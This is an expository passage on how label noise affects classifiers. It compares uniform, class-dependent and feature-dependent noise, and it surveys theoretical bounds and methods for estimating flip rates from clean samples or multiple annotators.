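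The same factor of two appears in the theory of adversarial noise, where a fixed rule determines every true label. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) recounts a lower bound due to Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz. In that argument, two candidate rules agree everywhere except at one input, which makes up a share $2\varepsilon$ of the data. An adversary who flips half the labels there makes the rules indistinguishable, and a learner that must commit to one answer gets all of those cases wrong if it picks the wrong rule. Blanc proved that a learner allowed to make random predictions can reduce the error to about $\varepsilon$. At the disputed input, for instance, it can toss a coin and be wrong half the time under either rule. Part of the factor of two therefore comes from the first premise, that the learner always commits to the top class.

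### An example with two kinds of input

Suppose there are three classes and two equally common kinds of input, with these clean posteriors:

| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear inputs | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Ambiguous inputs | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The Bayes classifier predicts A everywhere and is right 70 percent of the time. At the ambiguous inputs, which are half the data, A is more probable than B by 0.10. Relabelling just over 5 percent of the labels there from A to B, or just over 2.5 percent of all labels, therefore changes the prediction. Accuracy on ambiguous inputs falls from 50 to 40 percent, and overall accuracy falls from 70 to 65 percent, the largest drop that flipping 2.5 percent of the labels can cause.

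With 2.5 percent uniform noise, the posteriors at the ambiguous inputs become 0.494, 0.398 and 0.109. Class A still leads B by almost ten percentage points, so the classifier loses no accuracy.

Class-dependent noise falls in between. If a fixed share of A labels turn into B labels regardless of the input, that share has to reach 10 percent before B overtakes A at the ambiguous inputs. Class A makes up 70 percent of all examples, so this requires flipping 7 percent of all labels. Of those 7 points, 4.5 fall on clear inputs, where they have no effect.

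| Noise | Flip rate at which accuracy first falls | Accuracy just past that rate |
|---|---|---|
| A to B, ambiguous inputs only | 2.5% | 65% |
| A to B, all inputs | 7% | 65% |
| A to B, B to C and C to A, at equal rates | 20% | 65% |
| Uniform | 67% | 6% |

The difference grows with the flip rate. Moving 44 percent of the labels at clear inputs from A to C, and the 5 percent at ambiguous inputs from A to B, flips 24.5 percent of all labels. This lowers accuracy from 70 to 21 percent, again two points for every percent of labels flipped. Uniform noise at 24.5 percent still does not lower accuracy.

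For the Bayes classifier, the loss under uniform noise stays flat and then jumps. Worst-case flips do harm from the first one, but the bound limits the added loss to two points per point of noise, so a tiny flip rate can't cause a collapse. This is closer to the opposite of what Oyen and colleagues describe when they write that classification "degrades suddenly—not gracefully" if the usual constraints on noise do not hold.

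### Flips near the boundary and far from it

Oyen and colleagues defined five kinds of feature-dependent noise to find out which inputs do the most damage when their labels are flipped. They measure an example's distance from the class boundaries by the ratio $r(x) = m^*_k(x)/m^*_j(x)$, where $k$ is its true class and $j$ is the most probable other class. A ratio near 1 means the two classes are almost equally likely.

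| Noise | Labels most likely to flip | Wrong class that replaces them |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform-x | All equally likely | Random, in proportion to the clean posterior |
| Resampling | Those whose true class is improbable at that input | Random, in proportion to the clean posterior |
| InverseResampling | Those whose true class is probable at that input | Random, in proportion to the clean posterior |
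| GapMin | Those nearest a class boundary | The runner-up |
| GapMax | Those farthest from any class boundary | The runner-up |

Under GapMax the probability of keeping the correct label is proportional to $1/r$, and under GapMin to $r$. (As printed, the definitions fix the chance of the runner-up label at $\varepsilon$ everywhere while the chance of the correct label varies, so the two don't generally add up to 1. The experiments presumably rescaled them to reach the intended average rate.)

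Oyen and colleagues claim that GapMax is the worst case. Their abstract describes the harmful noise as targeting decision boundaries, which fits GapMax poorly because GapMax leaves the existing boundaries mostly alone. They are clearer in the body of the paper, where they say that the worst flips create new boundaries far from the true ones.

Whether distant inputs really are the costliest targets depends on how many labels the noise flips at each one. Suppose it relabels every example of the leading class at an input as the runner-up. That uses a share $m^*_k$ of the labels there and loses $m^*_k - m^*_j$ of accuracy, so the damage per flip is

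$$\frac{m^*_k - m^*_j}{m^*_k} = 1 - \frac{1}{r}.$$

This rises with $r$, which supports the claim. In the example above, it is 0.91 at clear inputs and only 0.20 at ambiguous ones. Flipping 2.5 percent of all labels wholesale loses 2.3 points if the flips hit clear inputs and half a point if they hit ambiguous ones. Most of the flips close to a boundary are wasted, because a few would have had the same effect.

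When flipping stops at the threshold, each percent of labels flipped lowers accuracy by two points whether the inputs are ambiguous or clear, so location no longer matters. Flipping 2.5 percent of labels can switch all the ambiguous inputs or about an eighth of the clear ones, and either way accuracy falls by five points. The second option requires noise that affects some clear inputs and not others. Flipping every label at an input always does less than half as much damage per flip. GapMax is therefore the worst placement of noise that overshoots the threshold, but not the worst noise.

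Choosing the runner-up minimises the number of flips needed to switch one prediction, but it may not maximise the loss of accuracy, because the runner-up is also the least bad wrong answer. Suppose the noise relabels all the A examples at the ambiguous inputs as C instead of B. The noisy posteriors there are then 0, 0.4 and 0.6, so the classifier predicts C and is right 10 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent if it had switched to B. If the flips stop at the threshold, switching to a less likely class takes more flips and loses more accuracy, but the accuracy lost is still at most twice the fraction of labels flipped. It is exactly twice for moving A to C at the clear inputs. At the ambiguous inputs the ratio is lower, because A and C would meet at 0.3 while B still has 0.4, and C needs further flips to overtake B.

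Resampling shows that feature-dependent noise can be harmless. Its simplest form replaces each label with a fresh draw from the clean posterior at that input. The new labels have the same distribution as the old ones, so the noisy posterior equals the clean posterior. In the example, this makes 38 percent of labels wrong but leaves the leads unchanged, whereas uniform noise always narrows them. Oyen and colleagues varied the noise level, and their version matches this simple form at only one level.

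### Results on synthetic data

Oyen and colleagues tested all five types of noise on their two-dimensional Gaussian clusters, with four, six and ten classes and the same small network as before. GapMax significantly lowered clean accuracy at flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2, far below the tipping points for uniform and class-dependent noise. At those rates, the noisy Bayes classifier could lose at most 20 and 40 points, respectively.

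The geometry of Gaussian clusters probably contributes to this. The ratio $r$ grows exponentially with distance from a boundary. For two equally common clusters of unit variance whose centres are 4 units apart, it is about 3,000 at a centre and about 160,000 one unit further from the boundary. Ranking inputs by $r$ therefore concentrates the flips in the most isolated parts of the data, where a large majority of the labels may flip together to the same class. With ten equally common classes, a flip rate of 0.1 is enough to relabel an entire cluster.

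The results in five dimensions were similar, with GapMax again the most harmful noise at low flip rates. But Oyen and colleagues observed that the difference between feature-dependent and class-dependent noise seemed to shrink as the number of classes rose from 10 to 30 and 50. The ten-class results may therefore exaggerate the difference for datasets with many classes.

They also tested two methods designed to cope with wrong labels. CleanLab removes examples that it classifies as mislabelled, and Co-teaching trains two networks together and gives less weight to suspicious examples. On the two-dimensional data with ten classes, both improved on ordinary training at a flip rate of 0.1. At higher rates, CleanLab had little effect and Co-teaching did worse than ordinary training. In five dimensions, CleanLab could do harm at low levels of feature-dependent noise. One likely reason is that such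 methods look for labels that conflict with what the network has learned from similar examples, and when most labels in a region share the same mistake, the conflicting labels are the correct ones.

The most informative result for the argument is that for uniform-x noise, which chooses the wrong class according to the input but flips labels at the same rate everywhere. Its effect on accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of class-dependent noise, and Oyen and colleagues infer that the dependence of the flip rate on $x$ is what matters. Five training runs on one fixed set of points could miss a small difference, but the premises imply much the same result. Where only two classes overlap, uniform-x noise moves the same fraction of each class's labels to the other, so it can't change which class is more likely until half the labels are wrong. In the three-class example, accuracy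 first falls at a flip rate of 57 percent. Oyen and colleagues' first statement of the conclusion rests only on the wrong class being chosen according to the input, which does little damage by itself.

### Testing the premises

The argument changes when the features determine the class, as they nearly do in a clear photograph. The true class has a posterior of 1 and every other class has 0, so all wrong classes tie as targets. The ratio $r$ is infinite everywhere, so GapMax cannot rank the inputs. Switching any input requires flipping just over half its labels and removes all its accuracy. The most damaging flips are still concentrated on some of the inputs, with a single wrong class at each, but it doesn't matter which inputs or wrong classes are chosen.

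Class-dependent noise can sometimes concentrate flips as effectively as feature-dependent noise. Suppose there are ten equally common classes with certain labels, and just over half the examples of one class are relabeled as another. The flip rate is 5 percent, and the classifier gets the whole class wrong, which lowers accuracy by ten points. This reaches the $2\varepsilon$ bound, so no feature-dependent noise could do worse at that rate. It is therefore too strong to say that *any* evaluation that ignores features is optimistic. The claim does hold for uniform noise below its tipping point, and for class-dependent noise with one flip rate for every class, which is the version that Oyen and colleagues define and test. It also holds at many flip rates that don't match whole classes. At 2.5 percent, class-dependent noise can relabel at most a quarter of one class, which doesn't change the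 classifier's predictions, while flips concentrated on half the inputs of that class lower accuracy by five points.

The first premise fails for networks that reproduce the noise in their predictions, like those of Chen and colleagues. Such a network has no thresholds, and moving a share $q$ of the labels at $x$ from class $k$ to class $i$ lowers its clean accuracy at $x$ by $q\,(m^*_k - m^*_i)$. When labels are certain, the drop is exactly $q$, whatever the input and whichever class the labels move to. Uniform noise is then as bad as any other noise at the same rate, so a uniform-noise test isn't optimistic.

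Where classes overlap, the location of the flips still matters, but the ranking of inputs by harm changes. The 2.5 percent of flips at ambiguous inputs that lowered the Bayes classifier's accuracy by five points would lower this learner's by a quarter of a point. Uniform noise at the same rate would lower it by 1.1 points, and moving A labels to C at clear inputs would lower it by 2.2. GapMax is right that location matters for this learner, but the worst case is only about twice as bad as uniform noise. Since trained networks behave partly like each kind of learner, the argument fits some of them better than others.

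The fourth premise may be the most demanding. In Diochnos's terms, freely choosing which labels to corrupt is poisoning, not noise. If chance instead exposes the same small share of labels to corruption at every input, the flips can't be concentrated beyond that share at any input. With a share of 2.5 percent, even an adversary who decides what happens to each exposed label can't change a prediction in the three-class example, because that would require flipping 5 percent of the labels at the ambiguous inputs.

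### Optimistic compared with what

Tests with uniform noise are optimistic compared with the worst noise at the same flip rate. This comparison doesn't directly show what noise a given dataset contains.

A theorem in *Label Noise* shows that noise is certain to preserve the top class for every clean posterior only if it is uniform at each input, with errors spread evenly over the wrong classes and a local flip rate below the uniform threshold. A uniform-noise test therefore uses the only shape of noise that is safe for every classification problem. Noise of another shape may still be harmless in a particular problem, as the resampling example shows.

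The same paper estimates how much human errors reduce accuracy in CIFAR-10N, a set of human labels for the CIFAR-10 photographs. In the noisiest version, 40 percent of the labels are wrong, so the $2\varepsilon$ bound would allow a loss of up to 80 points. The researchers trained one linear classifier on the clean labels and another on the noisy ones, both using features from a pretrained image model, and took their outputs as estimates of the clean and noisy posteriors. They conjecture that the noise changes the top class for no more than 4 percent of images. If so, these errors can lower the Bayes classifier's accuracy by at most four points. The estimate depends on how well the two classifiers approximate the real posteriors, but it would have to be far too low for human errors to come near the worst case.

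In arguing for realism, Oyen and colleagues expect wrong labels where the features are ambiguous, as with a blurry image or contradictory biomarkers. That describes GapMin or resampling noise. Their argument doesn't support the realism of GapMax either, because GapMax, the noise they found most harmful, puts errors on the clearest examples.

Errors on ambiguous cases can still change predictions, though there tend to be more errors than the change requires. For the 45-year-old patients described earlier, moving 7.5 percent of the labels from type 1 to type 2 would have been enough to change the prediction. The doctors got 22.5 percent wrong, which lowered accuracy by 15 points, a third of what the $2\varepsilon$ bound allows.

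## When input-dependent noise can be ignored and when it makes learning impossible

Label noise can vary sharply between inputs and still leave the best prediction at every input unchanged. With two classes, this happens whenever both classes have the same chance of a wrong label at a given input and that chance is below one half. Write $m^*(x)$ and $m(x)$ for the clean and noisy posteriors of class 1, and $\varepsilon(x)$ for the local flip rate. The formula for uniform noise then holds at each input separately:

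$$m(x)-\tfrac12=\bigl(1-2\varepsilon(x)\bigr)\bigl(m^*(x)-\tfrac12\bigr).$$

The noise moves the posterior closer to one half, by more at some inputs than at others, but never past it. If blurred images had a flip rate of 45 percent and sharp ones 1 percent, the Bayes classifier for the noisy labels would still match the one for the clean labels on both.

This stops being true once the flip rate also depends on the true label. Let $a(x)$ be the chance that an example of class 1 receives the label 0, and $b(x)$ the chance of the opposite error. Then

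$$m(x)-\tfrac12=\bigl(1-a(x)-b(x)\bigr)\bigl(m^*(x)-\tfrac12\bigr)+\frac{b(x)-a(x)}{2},$$

and the last term can carry the posterior across one half. Suppose class 1 has a clean posterior of 0.60 at some input:

| Class 1 labels flipped | Class 0 labels flipped | Local flip rate | Noisy posterior of class 1 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 0.54 | Class 1 |
| 49% | 49% | 49% | 0.502 | Class 1 |
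| 30% | none | 18% | 0.42 | Class 0 |
| 30% | 25% | 28% | 0.52 | Class 1 |
| 10% | 30% | 18% | 0.66 | Class 1 |

If 60 percent of examples truly belong to class 1, flipping 49 percent of the labels in each class leaves class 1 narrowly ahead. Flipping 30 percent of class 1's labels alone puts class 0 ahead, although only 18 percent of all labels are wrong. Flipping enough class 0 labels as well can restore class 1's lead. If 18 percent of all labels are wrong but most of the errors are in class 0, class 1's lead widens.

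The most damaging flips in the previous section were one-sided in this way, since they changed only labels from the leading class. So with two classes and local flip rates below one half, the harm comes from the noise's dependence on the label. Dependence on the input lets the flips concentrate where they change predictions. With more than two classes, equal flip rates make noise safe for every problem only if the errors at each input also spread evenly over the wrong classes.

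### Classification survives, but other goals may not

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, turned the first of these formulas into a guarantee about learning. They use "instance-dependent noise" for the case where the flip rate depends on the input but not on the label, which is narrower than the usual meaning. For this noise, they proved that any algorithm that is consistent on noisy labels is also consistent on clean ones. An algorithm is consistent if its error approaches that of the Bayes classifier as the data grow. If no local flip rate exceeds $\varepsilon_{\max}$, then

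$$\text{clean excess risk}\;\le\;\frac{\text{noisy excess risk}}{1-2\varepsilon_{\max}}.$$

The multiplier is 5 when the highest local rate is 40 percent and 50 when it is 49 percent. More data can make the noisy excess risk as small as needed, so a large multiplier slows learning but doesn't prevent it. Menon and colleagues also give a version that depends on the average of $1/(1-2\varepsilon(x))$. A few very noisy inputs affect this version less, but the clean excess risk may shrink more slowly as the noisy excess risk falls.

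The guarantee covers ordinary accuracy, where the decision threshold is one half. For any other threshold $t$, Menon and colleagues showed that

$$m^*(x)>t\quad\text{exactly when}\quad m(x)>t+\varepsilon(x)(1-2t).$$

Suppose a clinic wants to follow up every patient whose probability of disease exceeds 20 percent. With noisy labels, the right threshold is 26 percent for patients with a local flip rate of 10 percent and 38 percent for those with a rate of 30 percent. No single threshold works for all patients, so the clinic would need to know the flip rates to choose the right one for each patient. The same problem affects balanced error, which averages the error rates of the two classes so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. Class-dependent noise has the opposite effect, since it preserves the best classifier for balanced error but can change the best classifier for accuracy.

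Ranking also fails in general. A common measure of ranking, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a random example of class 1 receives a higher score than a random example of class 0. To maximise it, a learner has to order the inputs by their clean posteriors. An input with a clean posterior of 0.9 and a flip rate of 40 percent has a noisy posterior of 0.58, so it falls below an input with a clean posterior of 0.7 and no noise, even though both are still classified correctly.

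Menon and colleagues found a kind of noise that preserves the ranking of inputs by how likely they are to belong to class 1. The flip rates must be highest where the classes are hardest to tell apart and must fall, or at least not rise, as the input becomes clearer. They may differ between the classes, as long as class 1's flip rate doesn't rise relative to class 0's as inputs look more like class 1. Constant class-dependent rates also meet these conditions, so noise can move the classification boundary without changing the ranking. The conditions are fairly realistic, since one would expect human annotators to make more mistakes on hard cases.

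One experiment used images of the handwritten digits 6 and 7, leaving out those close to the boundary so that a straight line could separate the classes. Labels were then flipped with a probability that fell with distance from that line. With 16 percent of labels flipped, ridge regression, a standard linear method, was 98.7 percent accurate on clean test labels. With 45 percent flipped, its accuracy was 69 percent, while Isotron, an algorithm that learns both a linear score and an increasing curve that converts the score to a probability, reached 81 percent. No input's flip probability exceeded one half, so a suitable learner with unlimited data would have lost no accuracy. The losses therefore show how much a finite sample and the choice of learner can matter.

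### Nearest neighbours, support vector machines and linear discriminant analysis

Cannings, Fan and Samworth, in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, worked out how different the two flip rates can be. Where $a(x)+b(x)<1$, the clean and noisy Bayes classifiers agree exactly when

$$\lambda(x)=\frac{a(x)-b(x)}{\bigl(2m^*(x)-1\bigr)\bigl(1-a(x)-b(x)\bigr)}<1,$$

leaving aside inputs where the two classes tie. The closer an input is to a tie, and the more noise there is in total, the smaller the difference it tolerates. In the table above, flipping 30 percent of class 1's labels and none of class 0's gives $\lambda=2.1$, and the prediction changes. If $\lambda(x)$ never exceeds some $\lambda<1$ and $a(x)+b(x)$ never exceeds some $\rho<1$, the clean excess risk of any classifier is at most its noisy excess risk divided by $(1-\rho)(1-\lambda)$. When the flip rates are equal, $\lambda=0$,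 and this becomes the bound of Menon and colleagues.

The k-nearest-neighbour classifier assigns a new input to the majority class among the $k$ closest training examples. It remains consistent under noise that meets these conditions, provided $k$ grows with the dataset but more slowly. A larger $k$ averages out more of the noise. Cannings and colleagues quantify the effect of uniform noise when the class distributions are smooth. At a flip rate of 30 percent with five features, the classifier should use about 2.8 times as many neighbours as with clean labels, and its excess risk is then about 2.3 times as large. With 20 features, the excess risk is only about 1.4 times as large. Earlier studies that found nearest neighbours sensitive to label noise used small datasets and small values of $k$.

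Some noise even helps this classifier. If labels that disagree with the Bayes classifier are much more likely to flip than labels that agree with it, the flips make the majority label easier to detect. In the last row of the table, for example, the noisy posterior rises to 0.66. A doctor who tends to record atypical cases as the more typical disease would produce such errors. Cannings and colleagues believe theirs was the first formal result showing that label noise can help classification.

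Support vector machines, which fit a boundary with a wide gap between the classes, are similarly robust. They stay consistent under noise that preserves the Bayes classifier if they use a Gaussian kernel, which allows curved boundaries, and the features lie in a bounded region. Under somewhat stronger conditions, they also have the same guaranteed convergence rate as with clean labels.

Linear discriminant analysis is much less robust, even to uniform noise. It models each class as a Gaussian, estimates the classes' centres, common shape and relative sizes, and computes the boundary from those estimates. Wrong labels pull the estimated centres together and make the class sizes look more equal. Unless the two classes are equally common, the resulting boundary is usually in the wrong place, though parallel to the right one. In one example, 90 percent of cases belong to one class and the noise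 flips 30 percent of all labels. The Bayes classifier errs on 7.0 percent of cases. Linear discriminant analysis errs on about 8.6 percent with unlimited data, according to a formula that Cannings and colleagues derive. The overall difference is small, but linear discriminant analysis misses about 84 percent of the rare class, compared with 54 percent for the Bayes classifier. So even when noise leaves the noisy Bayes classifier intact, it is harmless only to learners that end up close to that classifier.

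### The error that no method can remove

When nothing is known about how the flip rates vary, some error is unavoidable. Im and Grigas proved a lower bound of $\rho/16$ for every method and an upper bound of $3\rho$ for empirical risk minimisation. Both bounds grow in proportion to the noise, so without further assumptions, no method that uses only noisy labels can improve on the worst-case guarantee of empirical risk minimisation by more than a constant factor of 48. Within that limit, methods can still differ considerably in practice.

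Their $\rho$ covers the worst input, but a similar bound for the average flip rate $\varepsilon$ is easy to derive. A classifier's clean and noisy errors can differ only on examples with wrong labels, so they differ by at most $\varepsilon$. With unlimited data, empirical risk minimisation picks the classifier with the lowest noisy error, whose clean error is therefore within $2\varepsilon$ of the best available, whatever set of classifiers the learner chooses from. No method can guarantee an excess risk below $\varepsilon$, even with unlimited data, which follows from extending the construction behind their lower bound to every input. Class 1 then has a posterior of either $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ everywhere or $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ everywhere, and the noise makes the two cases indistinguishable. A wrong guess has an excess risk of $2\varepsilon$, so every method has an expected excess risk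 of at least $\varepsilon$ in one of the two cases.

Anchor points, which are inputs whose true class is certain, don't help when label noise is feature-dependent. A photograph that could only show a cat is an example of an anchor point. Under class-dependent noise, the share of wrong labels at an anchor point gives the flip rate for the whole class, and a learner can correct for it everywhere. Under feature-dependent noise, it gives the flip rate only at that input. Im and Grigas included an anchor point for each class in their construction and put the ambiguity at a third input, about which neither anchor point provides any information.

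### Relative signal strength

A bound in terms of the flip rate is often pessimistic, because it treats a label flip that changes a prediction and one that doesn't as equally bad. Zhu, Gangrade, Zhang and Scott, in *Label Noise*, proposed a measure that separates the two. The relative signal strength at an input is

$$\mathcal M(x)=\min_j\;\frac{\max_i m_i(x)-m_j(x)}{\max_i m^*_i(x)-m^*_j(x)},$$

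where $0/0$ counts as infinity. For each class $j$, the fraction compares how far that class trails the leader under the noisy labels with how far it trails under the clean ones. The minimum picks out the class for which the noise has hidden the difference most.

One of their examples has three classes, with clean posteriors of 0, 1 and 0 and noisy posteriors of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The first class trails the second by 0.3 under the noisy labels and by 1 under the clean ones, a ratio of 0.3. The third trails the second by 0.5 and 1, a ratio of 0.5. The relative signal strength is the smaller ratio, 0.3. If the noise had made a different class the most probable, the strength would have been zero, because that class's gap under the noisy labels would be zero. The strength can also exceed 1. With two classes, it is $(m-\tfrac12)/(m^*-\tfrac12)$, or zero if that is negative, which gives 1.6 for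 the helpful noise in the table above.

Now choose a threshold $\kappa$, and let $\beta$ be the share of inputs whose relative signal strength is no higher than $\kappa$. Zhu and colleagues proved that, over all problems with a weak-signal region of at most this size, every method has a worst-case excess risk of at least

$$\frac{c-1}{c}\,\beta+\Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\kappa\sqrt n}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $c$ the number of classes. Empirical risk minimisation achieves

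$$\beta+\tilde O\!\left(\frac1\kappa\sqrt{\frac Vn}\right),$$

where $V$ measures the complexity of the set of classifiers, which has to contain the noisy Bayes classifier. The symbols $\Omega$ and $\tilde O$ hide constants and, in the upper bound, logarithmic factors.

The terms with $n$ shrink as data accumulate, but $\beta$ does not. In the hardest weak-signal problems, the labels carry no information about the correct class, so a learner can only guess among the $c$ classes and is wrong $(c-1)/c$ of the time. Empirical risk minimisation might get every such input wrong. With ten classes, the permanent error is therefore 90 percent of $\beta$ in one bound and 100 percent in the other.

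A lower $\kappa$ makes the weak-signal region smaller but increases the amount of data needed elsewhere. With enough data, a learner can use a very low $\kappa$, and the permanent error shrinks to the share of inputs where the clean and noisy Bayes classifiers disagree. How quickly it shrinks depends on how many inputs have weak but positive signals. If the share of inputs with signal strength between 0 and $\kappa$ is proportional to $\kappa$, the removable part of the upper bound falls roughly as $n^{-1/4}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of four.

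The flip rate $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ can be very different. Uniform noise over ten classes at a flip rate of 40 percent gives a relative signal strength of at least 0.56 at every input, so $\beta$ is zero for any lower threshold. In the earlier three-class example, flipping 2.5 percent of the labels changed the prediction at half the inputs, so $\beta$ is at least 0.5. The $\beta$ bound allows a loss of 50 points there, while the $2\varepsilon$ bound allows five, which is the actual loss. Neither measure is better in general, and the permanent loss of the noisy Bayes classifier can't exceed the smaller bound.

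The conditions for harmless noise are much weaker when the features determine the class. Zhu and colleagues proved that noise then preserves the Bayes classifier if and only if the correct label is the most common one at every input. The errors don't have to be spread evenly over the wrong classes. In clear photographs, the features nearly determine the class, which may partly explain why image classifiers often remain accurate despite a lot of noise.

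### Ignoring the noise in practice

Zhu and colleagues split training into two steps to keep a large network from memorising the wrong labels. They took features from a network trained without labels, then fitted a linear classifier to the noisy labels without correcting for the noise. The noisy labels can't damage the features, and a linear classifier has little capacity to memorise.

The tests used CIFAR-10N and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100N, with features from DINOv2, a large image model trained without labels. The comparison included ProMix, a leading method designed for noisy labels.

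| Labels | Linear classifier, noise ignored | ProMix |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, several people's labels combined | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10N, noisiest version | 95.7% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-100N | 83.2% | 73.8% |

These results show that a very simple method can compete with elaborate ones, but they don't isolate the benefit of ignoring the noise. Zhu and colleagues find that the accuracy of this approach depends on the quality of the features, and DINOv2's features are very good. The drop in accuracy from the combined labels to the noisiest ones is more informative. It is 3.0 points for the linear classifier and 1.3 for ProMix, so the specialised method is more robust by that measure.

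The three-point drop fits the earlier estimate that these errors change the most probable class for at most 4 percent of images. The drop adds little independent support, because that estimate also came from linear classifiers on DINOv2 features.

### Why one label per example is not enough

To correct for feature-dependent noise, a learner needs the flip rates at each input, and noisy labels alone don't determine them. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, give an example in which 70 percent of the labels at an input are class 1. The true class there might always be 1, with a 30 percent flip rate. Or it might be 1 with probability 0.7, with flip rates of 10 percent for class 1 and 23.3 percent for class 0. Both cases produce the same distribution of labels, so the learner can't tell them apart by collecting more.

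Structure in the noise can rule out some of these explanations. The unknowns under class-dependent noise are $c^2$ constants, but *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) points out that under feature-dependent noise they are $c^2$ functions of the input, which for images may have between ten thousand and a million dimensions. The paper proposes collecting a confidence score with every label.

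*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* uses the simpler class-dependent model and estimates its matrix from noisy labels alone. It also assumes that each label is more likely to appear on examples of its own class than on examples of any other. The guarantees apply only when a single matrix describes the noise.

Other methods let the transition matrix vary with the input but restrict how it varies. In *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) assumed that similar inputs have similar transition matrices, and reported better results than earlier methods on four synthetic and two real datasets. The assumption seems reasonable for blurred images, but it can't by itself separate the two explanations in the 70 percent example if either could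 hold across a whole neighbourhood of inputs.

*Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) divides each input into a part that determines the true class and a part that contributes to labelling errors. A version of the transition matrix becomes identifiable once the learner recovers the second part. Much of the difficulty then lies in recovering that part, which again requires assumptions about the data.

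### What a small clean sample adds

Expert checks on a small share of the examples can resolve an ambiguity that would remain with any number of noisy labels. In the construction by Im and Grigas with $\rho=0.2$, the posterior of class 1 at the ambiguous input is either 0.556 or 0.444, and the noisy labels are consistent with both. If it is 0.556, every wrong label there is a class 1 example recorded as class 0. If it is 0.444, every wrong label is a class 0 example recorded as class 1. If these are the only two possibilities, finding and correcting a single error is enough to identify the posterior. About one label in 18 is wrong, so checking 53 examples gives a 95 percent chance of finding an error. An expert who didn't see the original labels would have to label about 220 examples to distinguish the two posteriors with the same reliability. Much of the value of a clean sample therefore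 comes from having both the noisy and the correct label for each example.

*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* builds a method on this kind of paired sample. In its motivating case, software extracts pneumonia labels for a large set of chest X-rays from health records, and radiologists check a few of them. The large set is good for estimating the noisy posterior, and the checked set provides the flip rates. The method then moves the decision threshold on the noisy posterior from one half to

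$$\frac12-\frac{a(x)-b(x)}{2}.$$

When the noise flips 30 percent of class 1's labels and none of class 0's, the threshold is 0.35. The noisy posterior of 0.42 in the table above exceeds it, so the method correctly predicts class 1.

Errors in the estimated flip rates would misplace the threshold, so the method relabels an example only if its noisy posterior is at least a safety margin away from the threshold. The method sets this margin by cross-validation on the clean sample. The new label is the class the Bayes classifier would pick, not necessarily the example's true class. At an input where the clean posterior for class 1 is 0.60, every example becomes class 1, although 40 percent of them truly belong to class 0. This helps in training a classifier, because the new labels always match the best prediction for the input.

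Examples inside the margin either go to an expert or receive temporary labels drawn at random from the estimated clean posterior. Redrawing these labels in every pass through the training data keeps the network from memorising a doubtful one. As the estimates improve, the margin can shrink until almost every example has a reliable label. The researchers report significant improvements over existing methods for diagnosing pneumonia.

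The number of checked examples needed depends on the noise. Under class-dependent noise with a true flip rate of 30 percent for class 1, checking 100 examples of that class gives an estimate of the rate with a standard error of about 4.6 points, which shifts the threshold by about 2.3 points. If the rate differs between ten groups of inputs, the same precision requires 100 checked examples of class 1 in each group. If the rate varies continuously, the clean sample must be used to estimate a whole function, and the guaranteed convergence is slower. The method also requires $a(x)+b(x)<1$ at every input, and the checked examples must have the same flip rates as similar examples in the large set. A hospital that sends only its difficult cases for review could violate the second condition unless the features capture what made those cases difficult.

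### What several annotators add

Several labels for the same example can replace a clean one. Liu and colleagues proved that three labels are necessary and sufficient to determine the transition matrix at an input, provided that the labels are informative and the annotators share the same flip rates and make their errors independently, given the input and the true class. With two classes, three is the minimum because the clean posterior and the two flip rates are all unknown at each input, so three numbers are needed to determine them. One label per example gives one number, the share of labels that are class 1. A second label adds the share of pairs that disagree, and a third label adds the last number needed. For more classes, the proof relies on a theorem about three-way tables that Joseph Kruskal published in the 1970s.

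*Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) requires $2c-1$ labels per example, which is also three for two classes but 19 for ten. The difference probably comes from the condition that labels be informative, which for Liu and colleagues means that no class's pattern of errors is a weighted combination of the other classes' patterns.

Even three labels determine the matrix only up to the names of the classes. If most annotators mistake a husky for a wolf, their labels look like those for a real wolf, and their agreement makes the error harder to detect. A learner also can't infer the distribution of triples at an input from a single triple, so it has to pool similar inputs.

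Pooling labels from neighbouring inputs can sometimes replace repeated labelling. If an input and its two nearest neighbours share the same true class and flip rates, their three labels can be treated as three labels of one example. Liu and colleagues cite measurements in which more than 99 percent of examples shared a true class with both neighbours when the features came from a network trained on clean labels. With features from a network trained on noisy labels, the figure was in or close to the 80 percent range. The method therefore works best with good features, which may require clean labels or a model trained without labels.

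Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu (2024), in *Noisy Label Learning with Instance-Dependent Outliers*, considered data in which class-dependent noise explains most of the labels and a minority of unusual examples have their own error patterns. With one annotator, a flexible network can fit everything by treating the noisy posterior as the clean one, so knowing that the outliers are rare doesn't help to find them. With several annotators, the outliers can be detected. For example, three annotators and ten classes give each example a vector of 30 label probabilities. The vectors for ordinary examples all lie in the same ten-dimensional subspace, and an outlier's vector will usually lie outside it.

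Nguyen and colleagues proved that their method can identify all the outliers and recover the clean classifier to within an error that depends on the data and the annotators. One version of the theorem requires, for each class, an annotator who almost never gets that class wrong and an example that almost certainly belongs to it. Another version instead requires the ordinary examples to be sufficiently varied. Both versions require outliers to make up less than half the data.

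According to *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026), many approaches to learning from crowdsourced labels estimate how each annotator confuses the classes without using the features directly. Perhaps the most common approach passes the classifier's predictions through a model of the annotator's errors, then compares the result with the labels the annotator gave. This can correct for an annotator who often calls wolves huskies, but not for one who makes that mistake only in snowy pictures.

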